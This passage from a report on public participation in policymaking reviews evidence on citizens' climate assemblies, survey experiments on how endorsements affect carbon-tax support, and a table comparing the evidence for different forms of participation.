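The French members were unhappy with the government's response to their work. At their last meeting, they gave it 3.7 out of 10 overall and 2.5 for its chances of meeting the emissions target, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens' panel slams French government response*. Much of the public also saw the convention as a failure. Of the six assemblies, the French one had the most influence but also caused the most discontent, probably because Macron had promised so much.

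Experiments can test acceptance more directly. Kristinn Már Ársælsson, John Gastil and Pfeffer ran three survey experiments in the United States and one in Germany between 2021 and 2024. They described a carbon tax and told some respondents that it had been endorsed by a citizens' assembly, the government, an environmental charity or, in most of the surveys, scientists.

One version of the tax would have cost a household about $50 a month, and hearing about this cost made people like it less. Any endorsement then raised support and reduced opposition. Endorsement by scientists had the largest effect, while endorsement by the citizens' assembly had no more effect than endorsement by the government or the charity. A second version moved money from richer households to poorer ones. Endorsements of this tax increased both support and opposition, so on average they had no effect.

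These results count against the idea that people will accept a painful policy because citizens like themselves recommended it. An assembly costs far more than a letter from scientists, yet the letter was more persuasive in these surveys. In further experiments, Pfeffer and colleagues told people more about how an assembly worked, such as the range of scientists who had advised it. This made the assembly slightly more persuasive and helped to stop opponents of the tax from losing trust in it, though keeping their trust did not necessarily mean they accepted the tax.

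People may be more likely to see a decision as legitimate when they take part themselves than when they hear that someone else did. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues had Swedish school classes make a group decision in different ways, and students considered the decision most legitimate when they had been personally involved. This effect is hard to reproduce nationally because a country can't give everyone a place in an assembly of 150.

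Evidence on how assemblies affect the wider public is limited and mixed, and Saude and Suiter (2025) warn that they can have no effect or backfire. Pfeffer cites a 2025 study in which trust in the political system rose when officials honoured an assembly's recommendations and fell when they did not. An organiser who expects officials to ignore the results might therefore do better not to hold an assembly. But most of this research uses surveys about hypothetical or distant policies. People may react differently to a tax they have to pay, or to a delay that keeps a useful medical AI model from their doctor.

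### Which kinds of participation have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for changed text and weakest for better results, which take years to appear and have many other causes.

| Kind of participation | Changed text | Better result | Greater acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment on draft rules | Good evidence for business, much weaker for other groups | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |
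| Negotiated rulemaking | Some evidence that rules respond more to participants, perhaps unequally | Participants' own opinions only | Higher among participants, but no proven drop in lawsuits |
| Intensive environmental processes | Favourable, but from published cases that may overstate success | Favourable for the quality of decisions, with little on later environmental effects | Favourable among participants, weak for the wider public |
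| Publicly funded consumer advocates | Good evidence of lower allowed profits | Lower household bills, partly at the expense of other customers; no evidence on quality of service | Not tested |
| Citizens' assemblies on climate | Clear in France, little or none in five other cases | More ambitious proposals, but no measured fall in emissions | Small gains in surveys, no larger than from other endorsers; possible backlash if officials ignore the results |
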